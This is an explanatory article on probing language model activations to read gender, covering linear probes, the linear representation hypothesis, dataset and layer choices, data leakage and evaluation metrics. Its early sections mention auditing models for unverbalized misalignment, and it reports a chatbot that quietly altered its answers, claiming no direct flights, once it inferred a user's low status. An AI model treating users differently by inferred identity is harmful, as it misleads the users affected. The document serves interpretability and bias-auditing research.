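# Reading Concepts such as Gender from a Language Model's Activations

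## What it means to read gender from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make this prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often use these to recover more than the next word, such as the language of a passage, its sentiment, or the gender of the person who wrote it. People can't interpret the numbers just by looking at them, so reading gender from activations means finding a procedure that takes in the numbers and returns an answer, and then working out how much that answer tells us.

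One use of such a procedure is auditing models for bias. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a research plan from Transluce, says an overseer would want to know, among other things, whether a model treats a user differently once it has inferred something about their identity. The model's replies alone often won't show this. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chatbot with a side panel that shows, in real time, the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as read from the model's activations, and lets the user change those values. When the researchers set the user's status to low and asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot said there were no direct flights, though it had offered some before. A user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that it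 depended on their status.

Activations can also reveal things a model leaves out of its text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) names unverbalized misalignment as a current focus of the Anthropic team that studies the insides of models. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text catches less and inspecting their activations becomes more urgent. Unstated gender is less alarming than unstated misalignment, but gender is a good attribute to practise on because a researcher can often check the answer.

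### From a sentence to a list of numbers

To process the sentence "The nurse finished her shift.", the model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here the tokens are roughly "The", "nurse", "finished", "her", "shift" and the full stop. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's vector, and the running total is passed to the next layer. This running total is called the residual stream, and an activation here means its value at one layer for one token.

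The vector for the token "shift" reflects only that word at the bottom of the stack. A few layers up, attention may have added information from "nurse" and "her", so a procedure that looks only at "shift" may well detect that the sentence concerns a woman. Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so no information from "her" can reach the earlier token "nurse". Any femaleness at "nurse" therefore has to come from a stereotype attached to the word itself.

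In LLaMa2Chat-13B, the open chat model from Meta that Chen and colleagues used, one activation has 5,120 numbers. The model has 40 layers, so our six tokens produce 240 activations, or about 1.2 million numbers in total.

An attribute is the property someone wants to read from the activations, and it must belong to a specific person or thing. The nurse's gender and the gender of the user who typed the sentence are different attributes, and the sentence is good evidence only about the nurse. A readout is any procedure that takes activations and returns a value or description of the attribute. Many readouts use a direction, which is another vector of 5,120 numbers. Projecting an activation onto a direction of length one means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is a single number, which is higher for women than for men if the direction is a good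 one for gender.

### The idea comes from word vectors

The idea that a concept as loaded as gender might lie along a line is not obvious, and it predates today's models. It comes from word vectors, a simpler technology that assigns each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur together. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on these vectors reflects meaning: "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

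Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used this to measure gender in words that should have none. They took word vectors of 300 numbers, trained on Google News text, subtracted "he" from "she", and projected the vectors for occupations onto the difference. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. The order agreed moderately well with how stereotyped American crowd workers judged each occupation to be (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). It agreed much better (0.81) with the order from a second set of vectors, made with a different algorithm and different text, so the pattern was not specific to one news corpus. The same arithmetic also produced the analogy in the paper's title.

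The differences between gendered pairs of words are not parallel. The researchers collected ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and tested how well each pair could sort words that people consider gendered by definition, according to which member of the pair was closer. "She" and "he" sorted 92% of the words correctly, while "Mary" and "John" sorted only 75%. Names and words have meanings besides gender, which also affect the difference between the members of a pair. Still, one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, so combining pairs gave a cleaner gender direction than any single pair was likely to give.

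The other, odder finding is that the words "male" and "female" both fell on the female side of this direction, with "female" further out. The researchers speculated that this may be because people mostly write "male" in phrases like "male nurse". A positive projection therefore does not by itself mean "female", and somebody has to choose the threshold that separates the two answers.

The arithmetic is also less reliable than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early analogy test but under 30% on a larger one.

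### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis that grew out of this work holds that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch gave it a formal version for language models, and the core of it takes two lines. As Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set it up, the model turns a context x into a final activation λ(x), and every word y in the vocabulary has an output vector γ(y). The probability of y as the next word is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", take the logarithm, and everything else cancels:

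log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

So the model's log-odds of "queen" over "king" are a projection of the activation onto the difference between the two word vectors. If "woman" minus "man" and the differences for all other gendered pairs point the same way, then projecting onto that one direction gives the gender of the coming word for every pair, up to a scale that varies from pair to pair. They also proved that, under their definitions, adding a suitable vector to λ(x) makes the female word more likely without changing unrelated properties, such as the language of the text.

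Their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 mostly support this. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction far better than the differences between randomly paired words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The male-to-female direction did not distinguish French text from Spanish, as expected. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king". As the researchers added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five.

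The theorem carries over only partly to the readouts people build. It covers only the last layer, where the model turns activations into output words, and Park and colleagues state that they do not address the middle layers. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear readouts in those layers, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. The theorem also concerns a narrow attribute, the gender of the next word. It therefore gives some reason to expect that a probe could read the user's gender at layer 20, but does not guarantee it.

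The theory's claim about angles deserves more suspicion. Under a specially chosen measure of angle, concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be at right angles, and in the experiments they nearly were. But *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that this geometry shows up practically everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so a right angle between a gender direction and another direction is weak evidence that the two are separate.

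The phrase "the gender direction" can also mislead, because it suggests a single vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that stores a property from the vector that reads it, and a toy example with two numbers shows why they can differ. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to an activation when the person is a woman and (1, 1) when the person is a nurse. The activation is then (1, 0) for a woman who is not a nurse and (1, 1) for a male nurse. Both have a dot product of 1 with the storing vector (1, 0), so it can't be used to distinguish them. The reading vector (1, −1) works because its dot product with the nurse vector (1, 1) is 0, so being a nurse doesn't affect the result. It gives 0 for the male nurse and 1 for the woman, and it also gives 1 for a woman who is a nurse, whose activation is (2, 1).

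The linear representation hypothesis is false if it covers everything a network represents, since researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle, for example, but it is nearly impossible to refute if it covers only some things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify the model, layer, attribute and set of texts. This seems right, because "gender" has meant swapping "king" for "queen" in one study and biased assumptions about a nurse in another, and a result about one is not evidence about the other.

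Researchers use four kinds of method to find gender in a model's activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns a direction from labeled activations. Contrast pairs are texts that differ in gender and as little else as possible, so subtracting one group's average activation from the other's leaves a direction. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, a large dictionary of vectors whose sums reproduce the activations, and a researcher then searches the dictionary for entries that respond to gender. A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation and writes text about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the verbalizer's text mentioned users' gender and occupation when these could be inferred from the context.

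### Decoded, represented, used

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers extracted many kinds of information from activations, from parts of speech to sentence length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that period and cautions that it takes care to say what follows from the information being present. With gender, people regularly conflate three claims.

The weakest claim is that gender can be decoded, meaning that a readout recovers it on some set of texts. This requires very little of the model, since the starting vector for "her" is enough. A stronger claim is that the model represents gender, meaning that it has computed something that tracks gender across very different clues and doesn't change when only a correlated property changes. A probe can score well even if the model has no such representation. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts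 were mostly about men, a probe for gender could partly learn to detect French. The last claim is that the model uses the representation, so that altering it would change the output in the corresponding way. Lee and colleagues stress the difference between decoding and use, and no probe score can show that the model uses what the probe decodes.

The chatbot study has evidence on all three. Chen and colleagues had language models play male and female users, trained probes on most of the resulting conversations, and tested them on 480 others. The best gender probe reached an accuracy of 0.94, or about 29 mistakes, which shows that gender can be decoded in artificial conversations of this kind. Accuracy generally rose with depth, which the researchers took as a hint that the probe was doing more than picking up the raw words. The rise does hint at this, but later layers have also had more opportunity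 to gather word clues into the token the probe reads.

To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, the researchers added it to the activations while the model answered 30 questions where gender might matter, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to the gender the researchers had set, and succeeded for 80% of the questions. It succeeded for 93% when the direction came from a second probe, trained at the end of the user's message, even though that probe was slightly worse at reading gender (0.91).

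A poor score doesn't prove that the information is absent either. Probes on a small model trained on the board game Othello were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "yours". The model represented the pieces by player rather than by color.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Accuracy is the share of texts a readout classifies correctly, and it can make a readout look better than it is when one group is larger. If two of ten texts are by women and the rest are by men, a readout that always outputs "man" is 80% accurate even though it can't distinguish the two groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each group, which here is (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%.

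Suppose that a second readout gives each text a score, where a higher score means a woman is more likely. The two women get 0.9 and 0.4, one man gets 0.7, and the other seven men get 0.3 or less. With the cut-off at 0.5, the readout correctly classifies one of the two women and seven of the eight men, so its accuracy is again 80%, but its balanced accuracy is 69%.

AUROC doesn't need a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 0.5. Here the woman scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible woman-man pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.94.

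| Readout | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" every time | 80% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Scores, cut-off at 0.5 | 80% | 69% | 0.94 |
| Same scores, cut-off at 0.35 | 90% | 94% | 0.94 |

Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 classifies the second woman correctly without adding any errors. When AUROC is high but balanced accuracy is mediocre, the readout often ranks the texts well but has a poorly chosen cut-off.

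## Choosing the label, the texts, the token and the layer

Before choosing a method, a researcher has to decide what the gender label means, which texts to use, and which token and layer to take the activations from. These decisions can greatly change the result. With the same model, the same kind of probe can be perfectly accurate on one set of texts and close to chance on another.

### Whose gender?

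English speakers who hear "My cousin is a librarian" often picture a woman, although no word in the sentence marks gender. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) uses this example to distinguish several things called gender. Social gender covers what people expect of women and men, which is why listeners picture a woman here. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs." Referential gender is the gender a text gives to a particular person, in English mostly through pronouns. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, as in French, and English has little or none of it.

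A word can have male lexical gender without referring to a particular person, as "son" does in "Every son loves his parents." A pronoun shows how a text refers to someone, which usually but not always matches that person's gender. For example, some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" elsewhere.

With a chatbot, the label also has to specify whose gender it describes. If a man pastes "The nurse finished her shift." from a novel by a woman and asks for comments, a probe that outputs "woman" is right about the nurse and the author but wrong about the user. At the word "nurse", the probe may also be right only because of a stereotype in the model, since "her" comes later in the sentence.

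### What the common datasets label

| Texts | Whose gender | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Online biographies | The person described | Pronouns in the biography |
| Pronoun templates | The person described | The pronoun in the template |
| Stated self-introductions | The user | The user's first message |
| Role-played chats | An imagined user | The instruction to the model that wrote the chat |
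| Sign-off names | The sender of a letter | Whether the name is more common among women or men |

The best-known biographies are the 397,340 that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected from the web for *Bias in Bios*, covering 28 occupations. The researchers took each person's gender from the pronouns. People often write such biographies about themselves in the third person, so they probably chose the pronouns themselves, but the researchers could not be sure. For a harder, "scrubbed" version, they deleted the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs". The eleven do not include "mother", "wife" or "actress", so a probe on the scrubbed biographies may still be detecting explicit mentions of gender.

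Self-introductions give a cleaner label for the user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote templates in which a simulated user states that they are female, male or non-binary, or gives no information. The user then asks for advice over six rounds, on topics such as food and hobbies. They trained probes on the introductions alone, and accuracy there reached 100% by the middle layers in all three models. Then they made the topics clash with the introduction, so that a user who had said he was male asked about stereotypically female hobbies. With these clashes, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

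Some of those errors could come from the probe, which was not trained on conversations about hobbies. But the researchers also measured, without a probe, which gender word the model gave the highest probability, and stereotypes shifted that too. So the model's assumption about a user can differ from what the user has said, and a researcher has to decide which of the two the label should record.

Role-played chats mix a user's gender with gender stereotypes. Chen and colleagues generated their 2,400 gender conversations by asking GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to invent a male or female user and make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender. This instruction encourages stereotypes, and Neplenbroek and colleagues object that it makes their effect impossible to isolate. It also makes the labels easy to guess from the wording. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that uses only the text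 predicts the labels almost as well as the probes do. The dashboard was less accurate with real users. When 19 people tried it, its readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns, compared with 94–98% for the same attributes in the invented chats. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

Most of these datasets have only two genders. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that such a label "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". Chen and colleagues started with a non-binary category but dropped it, partly because the generated chats confused being non-binary with sexual orientation. Neplenbroek and colleagues kept one, but found no stereotypical foods or hobbies to go with it, so their non-binary users only ever meet other groups' stereotypes. (Attributes with more than two values also complicate the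 methods, which a later section takes up.)

With only two labels, a probe also can't mark a text as unspecified, which is the right answer for a lot of ordinary text. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show how much this matters. Linear probes reach an AUROC of about 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". In their example, an auditor then tests the same model on a realistic collection, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and gets an AUROC of 0.70.

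A short calculation explains most of the drop. Suppose 30% of texts contain a gender marker, and the probe handles those perfectly. AUROC compares a random text labeled "woman" with a random text labeled "man". Both contain a marker in 9% of such pairs and exactly one does in 42%, and the probe ranks all of these correctly. In the other 49% it can only guess. The AUROC is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2, or about 0.76. Hai and Li prove a general version for the best possible AUROC:

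α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here α is the share of texts with a marker, s is the distance between the two groups of marked activations relative to their spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that unmarked texts contain no hint of gender and fall midway between the groups. Stereotypes in supposedly neutral text can violate this assumption. Even so, a mediocre score on realistic text may mean only that most of the text gives no indication of gender. A perfect score on templates is weak evidence that the probe will work on other text.

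### Which token to read

A text of 200 tokens has 200 activations at each layer, and most probes take a single vector as input. The simplest choice is the last token's activation, since attention can bring information there from the whole text. Another option is the mean over all tokens. In "The nurse finished her shift." the first three tokens come before "her", so the mean combines three activations that may contain information from the pronoun with three that can't. In a long text with a single pronoun near the end, the share that can't is much larger. Averaging makes more sense for something spread through the whole text, such as writing style.

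A researcher can also add a prompt and read the activation at its last token. Chen and colleagues added "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message. The next word ought to be a gender, so the model is likely to gather its information about the user's gender at that token.

Tillman and Mossing, two OpenAI researchers, tested this approach, which they call prompted probing, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (April 2025). They used a version of GPT-4o and three sets of texts: 2,610 passages that experts had labeled for harassment, violence and other restricted content; 10,000 answers to factual questions, half of them wrong; and about 10,000 movie reviews. After each text they added a yes-or-no question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained a probe on the last token. They compared this with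 a probe on the last token of the text without the question.

The added question helped, most of all when there were few labeled examples. When probes were trained on English and tested on other languages, or trained on chats and tested on other passages, the prompted probes did at least as well as the plain ones in all four comparisons. Averaging activations over tokens did substantially worse than using the last token, and taking the maximum of each activation value over tokens also did worse. Putting the question only after the text worked almost as well as putting it both before and after. It also takes less compute, because the model can process the text once and reuse that work for several questions. None of the tasks involved gender, so an added prompt is worth trying for gender but may not help.

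The prompt also directs the model to the user's gender, so a good score shows that the model can infer gender when prompted, not that it had done so while preparing its reply. For a bias audit, it is better to read the activations at the end of the user's message, since the reply starts from there. This fits the dashboard results, where the probe from that token was slightly worse at reading gender but better at changing the answers.

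### Which layer to read

Researchers usually choose the layer with a sweep. They train a separate probe at every layer, pick the layer that does best on validation data, and report its score on separate test data. If they report the validation score instead, it is a little too high, because the best of 40 noisy scores is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues used the same 480 conversations to pick the layer and to measure accuracy, so their 0.94 for gender is inflated in this way. The inflation is probably small, since the standard error of an accuracy near 0.94 on 480 conversations is only about one percentage point.

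The best depth varies too much to copy a layer from an earlier study. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about 75% of the way through the model, while results in a study of names and writing style, discussed below, peaked at layer 5 of 28.

Even a proper sweep finds the best layer only for texts like the validation texts. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect when a text contradicts the model's memory. On held-out examples similar to the training data, accuracy was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. On claims drawn from biographies with an altered year, the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. The 0.98 is weak evidence for choosing layer 28, though, because random directions at that layer mostly scored anywhere between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same claims. With a small and uniform set of texts, one layer out of many can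 easily score high by luck.

The direction also changes with depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models, including sentiment and formality but not gender. At each layer, Henry computed a direction by subtracting the average activation of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Henry then compared the directions at the start and end of each stretch of layers around a peak in the separation between the two sets of texts. Their average cosine was 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Noise explains little of this, since two estimates from separate halves of the texts at a single layer had a cosine of about 0.97, though Henry measured this at the peak, where the estimates are cleanest. If gender behaves similarly, a direction from layer 10 will work poorly at layer 25, and researchers should fit a new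 one at each layer.

Henry also tested whether the best place to read is just after the direction stops rotating. Removing the direction there reduced the separation between the two groups more than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases. But removal at a later layer has an advantage regardless of rotation, because the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept. Compared with other layers at a similar depth, the chosen layer gave the larger reduction in only 263 of 493 cases, no better than chance. The August revision therefore attributes the advantage to depth, and finding the best layer still requires a sweep.

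### Keeping near-copies apart

A random split into training and test data works badly when groups of texts share a name or an author. If ten texts contain the name "Mary" and eight are in the training data, the probe can learn that "Mary" goes with "woman" and classify the other two correctly without learning anything about gender in general. Similarly, if several posts are by one author, the probe can learn to recognize that author's habits and favorite topics.

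*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) suggests how large the problem is in a study of false answers about scientists. One probe scored 0.904 when questions about the same scientist appeared in both the training and test data, and 0.765 when each scientist appeared in only one of them, though the number of splits also changed. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), duplicates shared between the training and test data pushed the AUROC close to 1.0 in a control where the probe should have found nothing.

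A leak can also lower the score. Yen's training examples came in pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels, as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" would be for gender. When a random split separated a pair, the probe tended to give the test text the label of its near-copy, which was always wrong. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, and rose to 0.56 once Yen kept both texts of each pair on the same side of the split.

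Splitting the data by family instead of by text prevents this leak. Hai and Li keep both members of a pair, and all texts from one template, on the same side of the split. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out entire settings, such as every story about a company, and trains separate probes for Chinese and English so that no test story appears in the training data in translation. The validation data must also be split by family, or the leak will affect the choice of layer.

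Splitting the texts is harder when families overlap. If 10 templates are each filled with the same 20 names, making 200 texts, holding out two templates still leaves every name in the training data. To test on new templates and new names together, a researcher can hold out two templates and four names. The 8 × 16 = 128 texts that use neither are for training, the 2 × 4 = 8 that use both are for testing, and the remaining 64 are discarded. Eight texts are too few for a score, but the researcher can divide the templates into five groups of two and the names into five groups of four, then repeat the test for all 25 pairs of groups, which tests every text once.

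### Names against writing style

Van Koevering and Field had to make all these decisions in *It's How You Ask* (August 2026). They had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two styles. The style that earlier research associates with women had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we". The style associated with men was more direct. They also added "Sign off as" and a name to each request, using the ten most common women's and men's names in the 1990 US census.

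They then ran 1,034 prompts in both styles, or 2,068 samples, through Llama-3.2-3B, averaged the activations over tokens, and trained probes at every layer. At layer 0, before any processing, accuracy was at chance for both style and the gender of the name. Accuracy for style reached 0.962 at layer 1 and peaked at 0.988 at layer 5. Accuracy for the name's gender also peaked there, but at only 0.717, and stayed between 0.61 and 0.68 in most later layers. They infer that explicit cues to identity take up a smaller part of the activations than style does.

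That inference is shaky. Neither label is the user's gender, since the name belongs to whoever sends the letter and plenty of men write "maybe". The instructions given to GPT-4 for the women-associated style also included using "she" and "her" more often, so the style probe may partly detect pronouns. Human raters found this style less realistic than the men-associated one (3.35 against 4.33 out of 5), so it may be easy to detect because GPT-4 exaggerated it.

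Averaging over tokens also favors style, because style runs through the whole text, while the name comes at the end of the prompt and can affect only the last few activations. The chance result at layer 0 is odd because an average of starting vectors is roughly a count of the words in the prompt, and a count of "maybe" and "we" should reveal the style. We would expect chance if the probes read only a final token that is the same in every prompt, so anyone repeating the study should check which activations the probes received.

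The way the data was split could have inflated the name score. Van Koevering and Field used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, without grouping by prompt or name. With 20 names in 2,068 samples, each name appears about 100 times, so it is almost always in both the training and test data. The probe could reach 0.717 by learning some of the names individually.

The names had no significant effect on the length or complexity of the replies, but style did affect complexity. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the name's gender but doesn't use it in writing. However, the replies appear to come from GPT-4 and the activations from Llama, so the two results may not describe the same model. A fairer comparison would read both attributes at the end of the prompt, test the name probe on names it had not trained on, and also take the replies from Llama. These changes could raise or lower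 the name score, since the averaging probably lowered it and the repeated names probably raised it.

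## Training a linear probe on labelled activations

After choosing a label, a set of texts, a token and a layer, researchers usually try a linear probe first, most often a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability.

### The procedure

The researcher first runs every text through the model and saves the activation at the chosen token and layer. This gives a table with one row per text and one column for each of the d numbers in an activation. The researcher then divides the rows into training, validation and test sets. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the whole procedure and use 64% of the texts for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.

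The researcher then standardizes each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a few columns with very large values would dominate the fit. The mean and standard deviation must come from the training texts alone, because including the test texts would leak information about them into the training.

For a standardized activation x, the probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

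Here w is the list of d weights, b is a single number called the bias, and p is the probability that the label is "woman". Training looks for the w and b that minimize the loss

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where n is the number of training texts, yᵢ is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first part is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. The second part is a penalty on large weights, known as regularization, and λ sets its strength.

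In a small example with three numbers per activation instead of thousands, a text has the activation (2, −1, 5), and the training set has means of (1, 0, 4) and standard deviations of (0.5, 2, 1). The standardized activation is (2, −0.5, 1). With weights (0.8, −0.4, −0.6) and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 1.6 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3, so the predicted probability that the writer is a woman is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.3)), or about 0.79. This text's term in the loss is log(1 + e^(−1.3)), about 0.24, if the writer is a woman, and about 1.54 if the writer is a man.

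These weights apply only to standardized activations. Dividing each weight by its column's standard deviation gives the direction for raw activations, which here is (1.6, −0.2, −0.6). Adding the direction to the model's activations, or comparing it with a direction from another method, requires this raw version.

To choose λ, the researcher trains a probe with each of several values and keeps the value with the best validation accuracy. The researcher then retrains the probe with that value on the training and validation texts together, and evaluates it once on the test texts. Near-copies can affect the choice of λ too. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) took 50 activations from each training sentence, so it held out all 50 together when comparing penalties.

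Many people don't tune λ and instead accept the default in scikit-learn, the usual software. Gao and colleagues compared tuning λ with a fixed penalty equal to that default, using six models and six datasets on topics such as sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech, but not gender. Tuning raised test accuracy at the best layer by 3.1 percentage points on average. It also made the direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the data and retrained, the resulting directions had a typical cosine of 0.90 with one another, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty.

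The choice needn't be precise. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports nearly the same scores for every λ from 10 to 10,000, with modest declines at 1 and 100,000. The default corresponds to 1, at the weak end. (Values of λ don't carry over between papers, because some average the loss over the texts and others add it up.)

### Why a perfect training score means little

Three points on a plane can each be labelled "woman" or "man", which gives eight possible labellings. If the points are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the women from the men in every case. With four points, this is not always possible. For example, no straight line works if the points are the corners of a square, with one pair of opposite corners labelled "woman" and the other pair labelled "man".

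The same thing happens in d dimensions. A probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, which are its d weights and a bias. Requiring it to output exactly +1 or −1 on each of d + 1 points gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. These have a solution for any labels, provided the points are in general position, meaning no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. In a model whose activations have 3,584 numbers, a probe can therefore fit up to 3,585 texts with any labels. If 300 texts are labelled by coin flips, an unpenalized probe will be 100% accurate on them and about 50% accurate on new ones.

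Random labels stay separable well beyond that point. Thomas Cover worked out the exact count in 1965, and *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates it for classifiers without a bias. With a bias, the number of labelings of m points that a linear classifier can separate is

2 × Σₖ₌₀ᵈ (m − 1 choose k)

out of 2ᵐ. For four points on paper this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16, and the two failures are the square with matching opposite corners and its reverse. When m is twice d + 1, exactly half of all labelings work. In high dimensions the change around that point is abrupt, close to a step, as the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains. With 3,584 dimensions, a probe can almost certainly fit random labels on 6,000 texts and almost certainly can't on 8,000.

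General position is a weak condition, and *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) lists common distributions that satisfy it with probability 1. But activations can violate it. For example, two prompts that end in the same token have the same layer-0 activation at that token, so no probe on that activation can give them different labels.

Separable data also make the penalty necessary. Suppose the example probe above classifies every training text correctly. Multiplying its weights and bias by ten changes none of the answers, but the sum of 1.3 becomes 13 and that text's term in the loss drops from 0.24 to about 0.000002. Without a penalty, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the result depends on when the software stops. The probabilities also move towards 0 and 1, which greatly overstates the certainty of the answers. With λ = 0.1,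 the same change would raise the penalty from about 0.06 to 5.8, so training settles on moderate weights.

A probe does not always need thousands of examples. In the study of tool calls, 90 labeled examples gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on test data, depending on the model, and 900 gave 0.89 to 0.96. A few texts can be enough to find a strong signal, but only the test score shows whether the signal was there.

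### The dashboard probes

The best-known gender probes are those used in the 2024 chatbot dashboard. Chen and colleagues trained them on 1,920 of their 2,400 role-played conversations. Each activation has 5,120 numbers, which is enough for a linear probe to fit those 1,920 conversations however they were labelled, so only the accuracy on the other 480 is informative.

They checked the labels by having GPT-4 guess each user's gender from the conversation, and its guesses matched the assigned gender 93% of the time. They took this as a sign that the labels were good. It also shows that gender could usually be inferred from the text, which fits the finding in *How High Is 0.6?* that a text-only classifier does almost as well as the probes.

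They trained one probe for "female" and another for "male", and argued that the system could therefore still represent a user as neither or both. That seems doubtful because, with only two labels, the second probe solves the same problem as the first with the labels swapped. Its weights should be the negative of the first probe's, and the two probabilities should add up to 1.

The researchers trained a "reading probe" on activations at the end of the added sentence and a "control probe" on activations at the end of the user's own message. To change the chatbot's answers, they added eight times the control probe's direction to the last token's activation at each layer from 20 to 29, and repeated this for every token of the reply. For comparison, they moved the activations the same distance along the reading probe's direction. For gender, the control probe did better by only four of the 30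 questions, which could be luck, but it also did better for age, education and socioeconomic status.

When Chen and colleagues asked the chatbot for the user's gender in a user message, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations and was right in only 10%. Starting its reply with "I think the gender of this user is" raised accuracy to 86%, still below both probes. In one case they examined, the correct gender was already the leading answer in the middle layers, but the last two layers replaced it with something else. A probe on an earlier layer can therefore recover an answer that doesn't appear in the chatbot's reply.

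The most useful test used comments from 3,044 real Reddit users whose gender was known from the short tags beside their names. The researchers gave the chatbot five comments from each user. Without retraining, the reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the control probe 0.70. The 0.85 is better evidence than the reading probe's 0.94 on role-played chats, because these users were not playing a role and the probe had never seen Reddit comments. However, some of the comments may state the writer's gender outright, and nobody has reported how well a text-only classifier would transfer.

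The mistakes in the user study were more stereotyped. The dashboard showed one woman as male after she asked for camping ideas, and another after she wrote that she didn't own any dresses. It also showed a man as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him. Although that reading was wrong about his gender, it matched how the chatbot was treating him, which is what matters for a bias audit.

### From stated gender to names and jobs

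A probe trained on role-played chats can learn the stereotypes the role-players used. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) avoided this in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* by training probes only on explicit statements, then testing them on cues that were not in the training data.

They wrote 2,500 prompts in which a user states their gender, race and class, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." They included the neighbor so that the probe would have to learn about the user instead of anyone the text mentions. Another 500 prompts were ordinary questions with no such information, and a quarter of all prompts were translations into ten other languages. They ran all the prompts through four open models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression on the last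 token's activation, with λ = 0.01 chosen from four values on held-out data.

At the best layers, the average AUROC over the three attributes was at least 0.990 in the three larger models and 0.921 in OLMo. These scores are unsurprising, since the prompts state the answer. The researchers don't mention keeping prompts from the same template on one side of the train-test split, so the scores may also be slightly inflated.

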